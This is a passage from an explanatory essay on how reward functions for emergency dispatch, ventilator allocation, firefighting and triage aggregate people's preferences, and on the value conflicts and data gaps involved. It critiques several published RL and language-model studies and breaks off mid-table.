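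### Answering to influence the result

People who know that their answers will train a policy may have reason to misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled fitting inherits this weakness from the Borda count. In the example with five voters, B wins if everyone answers honestly. If the three who prefer A pretend to rank B last, A wins with six points, against five for C and four for B. But if the other two expect this and pretend to rank C first, C wins with seven points, even though all five voters actually prefer B to C.

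Changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for picking one winner from rankings can be manipulated if three or more options can win and no single voter always decides the result. Methods that combine rewards can be manipulated too. If the county averages people's weights, the 60% who want 0.1 can claim to want 0, which lowers the average to 0.16 and produces plan A. The 40% can respond by claiming to want 1, which raises it to 0.4 and produces plan B. Under the MaxMin rule with the zero points used above, the minority would gain by understating how much they benefit from plan B. If they seemed to gain 1 unit instead of 5, the policy would follow B on half of all nights instead of one in six.

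Taking the median weight removes the reason to exaggerate. A resident who wants less than the median can't lower it by asking for even less. But the median in this example is 0.1, so the mild majority gets plan A however strongly the minority feels, as it would in a simple vote.

Manipulation is harder in practice than in a five-person example, because raters see only a few random pairs and don't know what others will say. One resident would have little influence, but a crews' union or a neighbourhood campaign could coordinate its members' answers, and the county would find it hard to tell this from sincere agreement.

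### Who takes part and who chooses the rule

Who answers can matter as much as how the county combines the answers. Suppose a tenth of residents live in the far district, and 90% of them prefer plan B to plan A, compared with 35% of other residents. In a random sample of the whole county, B would get about 40% of the votes, and the fitted reward would be higher for A. In a sample with equal numbers from the far district and the rest of the county, B would get 62.5%, and the fitted reward would be higher for B. Either sample could be accurate for the population it represents, so the county must decide whether to represent people equally, districts equally, or people according to how likely they are to need an ambulance.

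Conitzer and colleagues note that developers have often recruited raters through online labour markets. They suggest choosing representative samples of everyone affected, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, letting people elect representatives, or letting them delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and others who can't easily state their preferences may need someone to speak for them. In the county, this would include patients who are unconscious when the ambulance arrives.

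More preference data cannot settle these questions, because the county must decide whose answers to collect before it has any. It could ask residents which aggregation rule they favour, but it would need another rule to count their replies. The elected council, or another body accountable to residents, therefore has to choose the sample and the rule. It should do so before anyone knows the results, since otherwise an official could try several rules and keep the one that selects the plan she already wanted. The council can still use the data to show residents which plan each rule would select and who would wait longer under it.

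## What is disputed in emergency-response objectives

After a council chooses whose answers to count, it must decide what to ask. Disputes about emergency services usually mix questions of fact, such as how much a five-minute delay lowers a patient's chance of survival, with conflicts of values, such as whose delay matters more. Residents' comparisons can show what they value, but patient and traffic records are a much better guide to the facts. The researchers who built the systems below had to take sides in these disputes when they wrote their reward formulas, even if they didn't discuss the disputes.

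### Average waits and the worst-served district

The uncertain facts in the choice between plans A and B include how long ambulances will take and how much each extra minute lowers the chance of survival. If most of the harm came from the minutes after the tenth, plan B might save more lives as well as being more equal, and much of the dispute would disappear. If plan A saved more lives, people would still disagree about whether the far district is entitled to a tolerable service even when providing it means saving fewer lives overall.

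Tonwe (2025), in *OPTIC-ER*, presents a dispatch program for Rivers State in Nigeria with a reward intended to make it fair. For each incident $i$, the program chooses a facility $j$ to respond and earns

$$r = 1 - \alpha\,(t_{ij} - t_i^*)$$

Here $t_{ij}$ is the travel time from the chosen facility, $t_i^*$ is the time from the best available one, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Tonwe argues that this changes the aim from being fast on average to being as fair as possible everywhere.

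That claim doesn't follow from the formula. The best time $t_i^*$ is the same whatever the program chooses, so the average reward equals a constant minus $\alpha$ times the average travel time, and the formula ranks all policies exactly as average travel time does. Suppose the best facility is 7 minutes from a caller in town and 16 minutes from a caller in the far district. Sending help from those facilities earns the full point in both cases. If help for the town caller comes from a facility 9 minutes away, the reward falls by $2\alpha$, although she still waits seven minutes less than the other caller. The reward doesn't account for the inequality between the best times, which depend on where the facilities and roads are.

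In simulation, the program chose the fastest facility for every incident that a suitable facility could reach. In a test set designed to include remote places, only 197 of 500 incidents could be reached, and their best times averaged 31.17 minutes, compared with 10.60 in the training set. The program could therefore score perfectly even when journeys took half an hour, and its score left out the other 303 incidents. Tonwe found disconnected roads in the map data, so some of those 303 may be due to map errors. The system does more for equality by proposing sites for new facilities, which is not part of the reward. Tonwe estimates that one new healthcare facility in the Khana district would cut the average response time there from 18.96 to 5.25 minutes.

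Another approach is to give groups different weights. Repasky, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Joint Police Patrol and Dispatch*, trained simulated police patrols and a dispatcher together on the reward

$$R = -\Big(\sum_{\text{answered}} \rho_g\, t_{\text{response}} + \sum_{\text{lost}} 2\rho_g\, t_{\text{waiting}}\Big)$$

The weight $\rho_g$ depends on which group's area a call comes from. Lost calls are those that drop out of a full queue. In the test, one group had 20 busy locations and the other had 99 quieter ones. The researchers compared equal weights with halving the quieter area's weight. The table gives average response times in simulation steps.

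| Policy | Busy area | Quiet area | Gap | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, no training | 9.07 | 12.0 | 2.96 | 10.0 |
| Equal weights | 8.11 | 11.8 | 3.66 | 9.28 |
| Quiet area's weight halved | 8.95 | 11.7 | 2.75 | 9.86 |

The gap shrank by a quarter, mostly because response in the busy area became slower; response in the quiet area became only a tenth of a step faster. It is also puzzling that the gap narrowed at all, since halving the penalty for delays in the quiet area, which was already slower, should make its service worse. Judging by these averages and the numbers of lost calls, the policy trained with equal weights would probably score better even under the unequal weights. The narrower gap may therefore be an accident of training or of how the researchers selected the final policy.

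Repasky and colleagues also suggest that a fair policy might spend time in each area in proportion to its size. By that standard, patrols should spend almost five times as long in the quiet area as in the busy one, although the busy area produces about two-thirds of the calls. The ratio rose from 0.93 to 1.40. A county could move closer to equal response times while moving further from equal coverage, or the reverse.

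Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, study complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings about hazards such as faulty boilers, unsafe cranes and broken heating. Their programs decide which complaints to escalate, group together or defer. The reward is a weighted sum whose weights add up to one:

$$r = \alpha_1\,\text{speed} - \alpha_2\,\text{cost} + \alpha_3\,\text{equity} + \alpha_4\,\text{retention}, \qquad \text{equity} = -\left|\frac{n_{\text{high}}}{N_{\text{high}}} - \frac{n_{\text{low}}}{N_{\text{low}}}\right|$$

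Here $n$ is the number of correct escalations in high-income or low-income neighbourhoods, $N$ is the estimated number of real problems there, and retention means preserving housing units. With the equity term, one learning method came close to parity across income groups while processing about 4–7% fewer complaints. The equity term alone would be satisfied if neither group received help, so the other terms have to prevent that.

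The result depends heavily on $N$. Aldridge and colleagues cite evidence that some New York neighbourhoods report the same problem three times faster than others, and that richer neighbourhoods tend to report faster. Counting complaints therefore understates the problems in poorer areas. They propose correcting for this using duplicate reports, since many duplicates suggest that residents report readily. But the printed formula estimates the reporting rate as one minus the share of duplicates, so more duplicates lower the estimated rate instead of raising it. If 50 of 100 complaints from a rich area are duplicates, the formula gives 200 real problems, compared with 111 for a poor area where only 10 of 100 are duplicates. The paper also describes the correction as its most urgent extension, so it is unclear whether the reported results used it. They may show parity per complaint rather than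 per hazard.

### Present callers and later ones

Many services always send the nearest free ambulance. Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, call this rule myopic because it ignores the next call. Their program minimises the mean response time over all the calls it serves. When a call comes from location $j$, it picks the ambulance $a$ with the lowest value of

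$$t_{aj} + J(\text{ambulances busy after sending } a)$$

where $J$ is the estimated effect on later response times.

In the earlier example of the sprained wrist, sending the distant ambulance made the caller wait five minutes longer. Suppose it would also save ten minutes for anyone else who called from the town centre while the nearby ambulance would otherwise have been busy. If everyone's minutes count equally, sending the distant ambulance is worthwhile when the chance of such a call exceeds 50%. The county can estimate that chance from its records. But some people think that the person already on the phone has a stronger claim. If her minutes count one and a half times as much, the threshold rises to 75%, and the county cannot use a forecast to decide whether they should count for more.

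Hua and Zaman's learned policies reduced the mean response time by an average of three seconds in an imaginary region with 5, 10 or 15 ambulances. Hua and Zaman cite another study in which departing from the nearest-ambulance rule cut the share of late arrivals by 18%, but that share does not measure how late each ambulance is. Their own average leaves out calls that arrive when every ambulance is busy, because they assume that outside services handle those calls. The callers left out may be the worst served. *OPTIC-ER* avoids the dispute by assuming that every facility has unlimited capacity, so that no dispatch delays another.

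Minimising the average can also favour quick jobs. In a busy simulation by Repasky and colleagues, the jointly trained policy did better on incidents that took little time to handle than on longer ones. They suggest that the policy may prioritise short incidents because these free the patrols sooner. A county would need to know whether the longer incidents were also more serious.

### Lives, life-years and need

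Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and three patients who will die without it. A 70-year-old has a 70% chance of surviving with it and would then live another ten years. A 30-year-old has a 60% chance and would then live another fifty. A third patient, the sickest, has a 30% chance. Saving the most lives favours the 70-year-old. Saving the most years of life favours the 30-year-old, who would gain an expected 30 years, compared with 7 for the 70-year-old. Treating the patient in greatest need favours the third, if need means being in the worst condition. More accurate prognoses would improve these estimates but would not show which principle to follow.

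US states adopted different principles for allocating healthcare resources during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2023). New York's protocol aimed to save as many lives as possible in the short term, using the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, and ignoring age. Protocols in Maryland and Pennsylvania also favoured younger patients and those without other illnesses. The SOFA score predicts deaths among ventilated patients with only modest accuracy.

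Li and colleagues trained a program to allocate ventilators each day, using the records of 11,773 intensive-care admissions for training and testing. Its reward was

$$R = (\text{survivors} - \text{deaths}) - 0.1 \times \text{ventilators in use} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{patients in need} \,\|\, \text{patients ventilated})$$

The last term, for fairness, compares the ethnic mix of the patients who needed ventilators with that of the patients who received them, so it concerns access to ventilators, not survival. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$ but calls the term a penalty, so the sign should presumably be a minus.) The term also depends on group size, so the same proportional shortfall incurs a penalty roughly four times as large for Black patients as for the much smaller group of Asian patients. The objective counts every life equally at any age, which favours saving lives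 over saving life-years.

The table shows results when about half the necessary ventilators are available. Survival is a percentage of the number who would survive without a shortage. The parity ratio is the lowest allocation rate among ethnic groups divided by the highest.

| Protocol | Survival (%) | Parity ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 96.9 |
| Youngest first | 77.2 | 86.4 |
| SOFA score | 80.9 | 92.4 |
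| SOFA score, other illnesses and age | 82.0 | 90.7 |
| Learned, $\lambda = 0$ | 84.8 | 86.9 |
| Learned, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | 85.4 | 95.2 |

At this setting, survival rose slightly as fairness increased. Adding a penalty shouldn't improve the best achievable survival, so training without it had probably missed the best policy. Above $\lambda = 1{,}000$, survival began to fall, and at a million it had little effect on the program's decisions. A hospital can use the experiment to estimate roughly how much survival would fall for a given degree of equality, but it has to decide how large a loss to accept.

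Li and colleagues had no records of patients who needed a ventilator and didn't get one, so they assumed all such patients would die. In a separate test with daily reallocation, they lowered the assumed chance of death from 100% to 10%. The program's lead over a lottery shrank from 7.7 percentage points to 2.1.

The main experiment also prohibited taking a ventilator from a patient who still needed it. Without this rule, survival rose from 85.4% to 90.5%. US guidelines differ on whether to allow this. A doctor could accept the prediction that reallocation would save more lives and still believe it is wrong to take a ventilator from a patient who depends on it.

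### Rescue and crew safety

People disagree about how much danger firefighters should accept for a chance of saving someone. A crew arriving at a burning building may not know whether anyone is inside or whether the floor will hold, but having that information would not settle the disagreement. Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir (2025) report in *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* that many fire services in Ecuador traditionally emphasise self-sacrifice, while the Catalan Fire Brigade gives explicit priority to firefighters' safety.

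Osman and colleagues built a simulated apartment fire for training recruits. After consulting members of the Catalan brigade, they chose two values that often conflict. Professionalism means following procedures, including those for safety, and proximity means responding quickly to the needs of the people affected. They scored each action by hand on both values, from −1 to 1.

In a severe fire with poor visibility, evacuating an occupant immediately scores 0 for professionalism and 1 for proximity. Finding out more about the situation first scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. If proximity has weight $w$ and professionalism has weight $1 - w$, the weighted score is $w$ for immediate evacuation and $1 - 1.5w$ for finding out more. For this step alone, immediate evacuation scores higher when $w$ exceeds 0.4.

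A fire service could object to the scores as well as the weight. The most dangerous evacuation gets a neutral score for professionalism, while preparing equipment that is already prepared gets −1. The scores also don't depend on whether anyone survives. Osman and colleagues leave $w$ open, and their program calculates a range of policies, none of which could do better on one value without doing worse on the other, so trainees can see the conflict. The researchers have run the simulation but not yet tested it with trainees.

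### Infections and restrictions

In an epidemic, people disagree about facts, including how many infections a closure prevents, how many people comply, and how the closure affects incomes and schooling. They also disagree about how to weigh deaths against lost schooling, income and freedom, especially when these losses fall on different people. A single term in a reward function can mix questions of fact and value. For example, the political cost in the lockdown simulator could represent predicted unrest, which is partly a question of fact, or people's claim not to be confined, which is a question of values.

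A council's values also determine which facts it needs. Suppose closing schools for a month would prevent between 20 and 80 deaths. Members who would close them to prevent 10 deaths can decide without a better forecast, and so can members who would require at least 100. Only members whose threshold lies between 20 and 80 need a better forecast.

### Questions the law has closed

Law has already settled some questions that a council or its residents might otherwise decide. Article 12 of the *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949) allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. It also prohibits adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion or political opinions, so an army doctor may not treat her own side's wounded first because of their nationality. The rule covers wounded and sick members of armed forces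 and certain others in armed conflict, so it doesn't govern a county's ordinary ambulance service. It also doesn't fully determine how to compare two patients who both have urgent medical needs.

Anti-discrimination law restricted how US states could plan to ration ventilators in 2020. That April, the federal health department's civil rights office closed a complaint against Alabama after the state withdrew a plan that allegedly allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Pennsylvania revised its plan the same month so that particular disabilities would not automatically lower a patient's priority. These cases ruled out some grounds for ranking patients, but states still had to choose, for example, between holding a lottery and prioritizing patients by their chance of short-term survival.

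A prohibition differs from a large negative weight, which a large enough benefit can outweigh. Suppose a military hospital's reward subtracts 5 points whenever nationality decides who is treated first. If treating its own soldiers first would return enough of them to duty to earn 6 points, the program will break the law. With a penalty of 50 points, it would still break the law for any benefit worth more than 50. Article 3, in the Centre for International Law's *1949 Geneva Convention I* (1949), prohibits acts such as murder and hostage-taking "at any time and in any place whatsoever", so no benefit can justify them.

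Learning the weight from comparisons would make matters worse, because most raters might favour their own side's wounded, and their answers would then teach the program to do what the law forbids. The law is partly meant to protect people from what a majority may want under pressure.

Developers can implement a prohibition by removing the forbidden actions before the program searches for the best action. Li and colleagues enforced their rule against withdrawing ventilators this way, so no value of $\lambda$ could override it. The program first left ventilators with the patients already using them, then gave the rest to the new patients with the greatest predicted improvement.

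It is harder to stop a program from deciding for a prohibited reason, such as race, than to stop it from taking a prohibited action. Li and colleagues cite a study that found Black patients were less likely to be allocated ventilators under most of the state protocols it examined. Even if a protocol never mentions race, the other information it uses can produce unequal results. A hospital therefore has to check who receives treatment as well as remove race from the program's inputs.

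Aldridge and colleagues argue against treating equity as a constraint, partly because earlier research found that efficient city services also tend to be more equal. That is reasonable when deciding how evenly to spread inspections, where a small difference may be acceptable, but it doesn't suit rules that prohibit refusing treatment on certain grounds. Even they would set a limit, suspending a program whose escalation rates differed between groups by more than 0.05.

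### Why emergencies provide poor feedback

Where the law leaves a choice, the county can ask residents, but emergencies make their answers hard to collect and interpret. The most important events are rare. If a major incident occurs on one night in 500, 1,000 comparisons between pairs of randomly chosen nights will include only about four such nights, so a reward model could predict nearly all the answers correctly without learning anything about disasters. The county can show raters simulated disasters instead, but then it depends on the simulator and on people's judgements about situations they have never faced. Learning from experts' behaviour is also difficult. Osman and colleagues set their scores by hand because records of how firefighters act on their values are scarce.

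Outcomes are known late and depend heavily on luck. A rater who watches a night of dispatching doesn't see which patients are alive a month later, and a good decision can still end in a death. If a new policy raised survival after cardiac arrest from 10% to 12%, a county would need about 3,800 cases under each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few counties have that many cardiac arrests in a year, so raters often have to judge decisions without knowing whether they helped.

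Existing policies also determine which outcomes get recorded. Aldridge and colleagues point out that neighbourhoods with fewer escalated complaints have fewer recorded defects, partly because fewer inspections take place there. A program trained on those records may send even fewer inspectors to these neighbourhoods, and its next version will then learn from records with larger gaps. They suggest escalating a random sample of low-priority complaints to find out what the program misses. An ambulance service with spare crews could likewise send them to some calls it would normally handle by phone, but it could hardly withhold ambulances from serious calls to measure the effect on survival.

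The people most affected, such as unconscious patients, often can't give their judgement when the decision is made. If the county surveys patients afterwards, it hears only from survivors, who may judge the service more kindly than those who died would have. Asking everyone in advance avoids that bias, and people who don't know which emergency they will face may judge more impartially. But residents of the far district already know where they live, so they may be less impartial, and healthy people may misjudge how they would feel about life after a serious injury.

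## Studies that learn values for fire, triage and public health decisions

Emergencies supply little feedback for a computer to learn from, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One group chose values for simulated firefighters and calculated the answers they would give. Another measured how military medics differ in their judgements and steered a language model to match them. A third had a language model turn written instructions about health workers' phone calls into reward functions.

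### Two rewards for a simulated firefighter

Osman and colleagues scored each action in their simulated fire by hand, once for professionalism and once for proximity, but did not set the weights on the two values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, tests whether a computer can infer both the scores and the weights. A fire service would need this if its instructors could recognise professional conduct but couldn't score it.

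The simulated firefighter works in a burning high-rise. Each of the 1,200 possible situations combines the severity of the fire, the number of people still inside, the firefighter's health, how much he knows about the building and whether his equipment is ready. He has seven possible actions, such as evacuating people or containing the fire. A hidden table scores each action on both values, one of which, proximity, here means saving lives at all costs.

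The computer first learns a separate reward for each value. It receives 10,000 pairs of runs, each 50 actions long, with a graded answer for every pair:

$$y = \sigma\big(A(\tau_1) - A(\tau_2)\big)$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is a run's total score on the value in question, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve from the Bradley-Terry model. An ordinary comparison records only which run was better, but $y$ also shows by how much. A grade of 0.62 means the first run scored 0.5 more, and 0.88 means it scored 2 more. The computer fits a neural network to these grades using the cross-entropy loss.

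The size of each difference matters because the next step adds the two rewards. In the earlier example of a severe fire, evacuating immediately scored higher than finding out more first when the weight on proximity exceeded 0.4. Suppose the computer learned the right order of actions for each value but doubled every proximity score. Evacuation would then score higher at any weight above 0.25, so the computer would wrongly conclude that a firefighter with a weight of 0.3 wants to evacuate immediately, when he wants to find out more first.

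The study proves that graded answers prevent this if a chain of comparisons connects all the runs and the network can represent the true reward. A perfect fit then gives every run its true total plus the same constant, so the runs stay in the correct order whatever the weights. The proof covers only the runs in the data, so the researchers also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 random pairs. With six sets of weights, the rewards ordered between 98.7% and 99.5% of the pairs correctly.

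The computer then uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer each agent's weights from its behaviour. It adjusts the weights until the resulting policy takes each action in each situation about as often as the agent does. The researchers tried this with six simulated agents. The table shows average scores over 1,000 runs for three of them.

| True weights (professionalism, proximity) | Recovered weights | Professionalism score (agent, learned policy) | Proximity score (agent, learned policy) |
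|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.001, 1.000 | 4.25, 4.24 | 3.50, 3.48 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 4.53, 4.52 | 3.28, 3.26 |
| 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 4.91, 4.91 | 2.92, 2.92 |

The learned policies match the agents almost exactly, and the combined rewards predicted over 99% of each agent's preferences between random runs.

### What the firefighter results leave untested

This study used simulated agents and no firefighters. A computer generated the agents' values, answers and behaviour, and it generated the behaviour with the same procedure that the algorithm uses to predict it. The researchers also gave the algorithm each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of its decisions. The near-perfect weights therefore don't show how many recorded incidents a fire service would need, or what would happen if its crews didn't weigh their values in this way.

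The graded answers would be hard to get from people. An instructor might say that one run was more professional than another, but is unlikely to say that it was 0.5 more professional. The study suggests asking for ratings and converting them, so that ratings of 7 and 5 become a grade of 0.88. But if an instructor uses the whole scale for proximity and only the middle for professionalism, the two rewards will have mismatched sizes, as in the doubling example. Collecting the answers would also be slow, since 10,000 comparisons at one minute each would take 167 hours.

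High accuracy also doesn't show that the hidden table describes professionalism correctly. According to the study, evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. But the printed formula for evacuation, 1 − 0.2 × fire intensity − 0.1 × knowledge, makes it less professional when he knows more. An algorithm that learned this table perfectly would reproduce the apparent error, and no accuracy test against the same table could reveal it. An experienced firefighter might notice it by reading the learned scores.

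A second test, with simulated drivers on a road network based on Shanghai's, shows that the learned weights can be unreliable when objectives are correlated. Roads that save fuel often save time too, so different weights can lead to nearly the same routes. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. These weights still predicted 95% of the driver's preferences, so they would be good enough to plan his routes, but anyone who read them as his values would wrongly conclude that he cared about sustainability. A fire service would face the same problem if the crews that followed procedure most closely also tended to rescue the most people.

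### Groups of simulated firefighters

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method for societies on 15 simulated firefighters in a smaller version of the same building. Three firefighters shared each of five sets of weights. For each pair of runs, the firefighters chose the one they preferred or said they were indifferent, instead of giving grades. They answered once overall and once for each value.

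The algorithm groups the firefighters by which set of weights best predicts their answers. During training, it also asks them about runs from the groups' latest policies. The researchers compared it with a version that uses only a fixed set of answers and with an earlier method that asks fresh questions but forms groups only after training.

| Method | Held-out preferences predicted | Largest shortfall |
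|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of answers | 91.5% | 46.7 |
| Fresh questions, groups formed afterwards | 92.2% | 1.24 |
| Fresh questions, groups formed during training | 96.8% | 0.17 |

The shortfall is the largest gap, across all possible weights, between the best achievable score and the score of the best group policy. The first two methods predicted preferences about equally well, but one produced policies that the researchers call incompetent, while the other's policies came fairly close to the best possible. The rewards learned from fixed answers failed in situations that the trained policies reached. The methods differ in more than their questions, so fresh questions may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, a fire service couldn't have told the two methods apart by checking held-out answers.

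The groups are less certain than the accuracy suggests. The new method found four groups in eight of its ten training runs and five in the other two. On average, the two most similar groups disagreed about only 5% of pairs, while the model mispredicted about 3% of the firefighters' preferences, so the difference between those groups was not much larger than the model's error. Some groups with different preferences also ended up with the same policy. A fire chief could use such groups to see roughly how opinion divides, but shouldn't treat their exact number as a fact about the crews.

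A computer again generated these answers, and all 15 simulated firefighters used the same table of scores, so they agreed on what each value meant. The first stage alone used 100 pairs per firefighter with three questions about each, or 4,500 answers. Real crews might give that many over several months, though probably not with the same care throughout.

### Steering a language model to match a medic

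Military triage research involving real people includes In the Moment, a programme on difficult decisions about which experts disagree, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* gives the hypothesis that people will more willingly delegate such decisions to an algorithm that can match how they decide. The programme describes people by "key decision-making attributes", which are factors other than competence that shape an expert's choices, such as values and how much information the expert needs before acting. DARPA has no fixed list of these attributes and looks for ones that predict trust.

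McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four attributes:

| Attribute | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | Ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened |
| Affiliation focus | Favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit |
| Personal safety | Puts the medic's own safety first when there is danger |
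| Search or stay | Looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found |

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the programme's researchers, shows how to steer a language model towards such an attribute. It presents the Medical Triage Alignment dataset, a set of 62 written scenarios. Each scenario offers choices that express a high or low level of an attribute. The six attributes are protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for current patients, moral desert and utilitarianism. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the choices, and at least one other researcher reviewed each label.

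The researchers steer the model by adding a description of the attribute at the desired level to its instructions. In a refined version, they also collect answers under the opposite description and subtract those from each choice's score. Suppose the target is high fairness, and the model picks choice A four times out of five when told to be fair but only once out of five when told to be unfair, picking choice B the other times. Choice A then scores 4 − 1 = 3 and choice B scores 1 − 4 = −3, so the system picks A.

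The test scores each scenario once for a high target and once for a low one. A model that ignores the target gives the same answer both times, so it is right about half the time. With the added description, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 matched 79.6% of high targets and 76.1% of low ones. The refined version raised these figures to 83.0% and 86.4%. The same technique barely helped Falcon, another open model, which stayed below 50% on both.

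*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer models, using only the added description. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 75.0% and one with 70 billion averaged 74.1%, so size made no visible difference. The test is too small for finer comparisons. Fairness has only six scenarios, so changing one answer moves its score by about eight percentage points. The scenario writers also meant the labels to be obvious, and the choices in real triage don't differ so neatly in one attribute.

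In one scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. Without steering, the model chose to treat the thief first because of his injuries. In the same scenario with a target of high moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first, and its output gave the reason that he had more "moral merit".

A later design gives the language model less control over the choice. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the programme's contractors, describes a language model that rates every option on each attribute. A simple formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target profile. Suppose one option rates 0.1 for merit focus and 0.9 for affiliation focus, and another rates 0.6 and 0.5. If the target profile is that of a medic who scores 0.2 and 0.7, the formula picks the first option, and if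 the medic scores 0.7 and 0.4, it picks the second. People can at least inspect and challenge the ratings.

Neither design learns a reward model from the medic's answers or trains a policy on one. Matching a different medic means changing only the target, not the language model, but the system uses no information about him beyond his attribute scores. Two medics with the same four scores get the same decisions even if they disagree about whether to treat children first. The formula also selects the closest match to a profile rather than the greatest benefit, so a patient's chance of survival counts only if one of the attributes captures it.

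### What the medical staff trusted

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant first answered questions that measured their attributes. The researchers then chose one target profile close to the participant's own and another far from it. Participants saw decisions from systems steered to each profile and from an unsteered baseline, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

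Participants tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own. The correlation between this alignment and trust was 0.22 when the researchers steered one attribute and 0.23 when they steered several. Both correlations are statistically significant, but alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

When asked which system they would rather delegate to, participants chose the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time. This result is compatible with the correlation, although it looks much stronger. Suppose one medic gives the aligned system a 4 and the baseline a 3, while a more trusting medic gives them 7 and 6. Both choose the aligned system, although the ratings differ by three points between the medics and only one point between the systems. A forced choice removes the differences between people, but it does not show how small each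 person's preference is.

The 85% result matches the goal that Kitware reports for the programme's second phase, which was to raise this preference from 60% to 85%. It measures preference for the aligned system over an unsteered language model. Participants didn't compare the system with a trusted colleague or a written triage protocol, and the forced choice didn't let them reject both systems.

McVay and colleagues also tested whether the attribute scores predict behaviour in virtual reality, where participants could move about and act more freely. The scores predicted the order in which people treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to a threat. The slides do not give the sizes of these effects, but the results suggest that the questions measure tendencies that also appear when people act.

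None of this shows that the aligned decisions are right. Two medics with opposite scores for affiliation focus may trust different systems that make opposite decisions about the same patient. A system that matches a medic who strongly favours his own unit may break the Geneva Convention's rule on the order of treatment. People may also trust a system more only because it agrees with them, as they did in the experiments on sycophancy.

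Matching a decision system to each medic also makes a patient's treatment depend on who is on duty. This is already true of human medics, but a service that installs such a system could reduce the variation and would instead be preserving it. The issue becomes more serious in the programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 and aims to delegate decisions without human supervision. A service could set one profile for everyone, but it would need a way to choose among its medics' profiles and to include patients, whose attributes nobody measured.

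### Turning an instruction into a reward

In public health, language models have written reward functions for a task much like dispatch. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated voice messages about preventive care to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers also phone some of the women to keep them listening, but there are far more women than the workers can call.

Researchers treat this as a restless bandit problem. Each mother is either listening or not, and her state can change from week to week whether or not anyone calls her. The program estimates how much a call to each mother would increase the reward and assigns the available calls to the mothers with the largest increases. Suppose a call would raise one mother's chance of listening next week from 20% to 50%, and another's from 60% to 70%. If every listener counts equally, the first mother gets the call. If the second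 mother counts four times as much because she has a low income, her gain becomes 0.4 against 0.3, and she gets the call instead. The expected number of listeners is then 0.2 lower than if the program had called the first mother.

*A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a health official change such weights by writing a sentence, such as a request to favour mothers with low incomes. A language model receives the sentence and a list of facts recorded about each mother, and writes several reward functions as computer code. The system trains a policy on each one and simulates the results. The language model then uses a summary of who benefited to pick the reward function that best fits the sentence, which serves as an example for the next round.

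The researchers built their simulator from anonymised ARMMAN data, so the mothers' characteristics and the shortage of calls reflect a real programme. They used Google's Gemini Pro and report that its tuning came close to human level. For each instruction, they tested the language model against a reward it never saw, which they treated as the instruction's true meaning. The results therefore show that the model can usually turn a clear request into suitable code, but not that the request was wise. No mother or health worker judged the outcomes.

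The summary given to the language model shows each group's share of all the good outcomes, which can rise without the group benefiting. Suppose 40 low-income mothers and 60 others are listening. If a new reward leaves the 40 unchanged but causes 20 of the others to stop listening, the low-income mothers' share rises from 40% to 50%. In the summary, this would look like progress towards the official's goal, although no low-income mother had gained anything.

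### A separate rule for choosing the reward

Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found related faults when they tested a version of this method. When instructed to favour two groups, such as older people and people with little education, the language model sometimes picked a reward that clearly favoured one of them. In other cases it picked a reward that harmed one group, even when another candidate was better for both. An instruction to favour people with low incomes also reduced the benefit to highly educated people, who were not part of the instruction.

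Their remedy, the Social Choice Language Model, separates writing rewards from choosing among them. A language model still writes the candidates. A separate component, the adjudicator, scores each candidate on every part of the instruction, usually by simulating the resulting policy. It then combines the scores using a social welfare function that the user has chosen. The function is a generalised average of the scores $s_1, \dots, s_\ell$:

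$$f_p = \left(\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, so the adjudicator picks the reward with the highest total. As $p$ approaches 0, it picks the reward with the highest product, which penalises very unequal scores. As $p$ goes to minus infinity, only the lowest score matters. Three invented candidates show how much depends on the choice:

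| Candidate | Low-income mothers | Older mothers | Total | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
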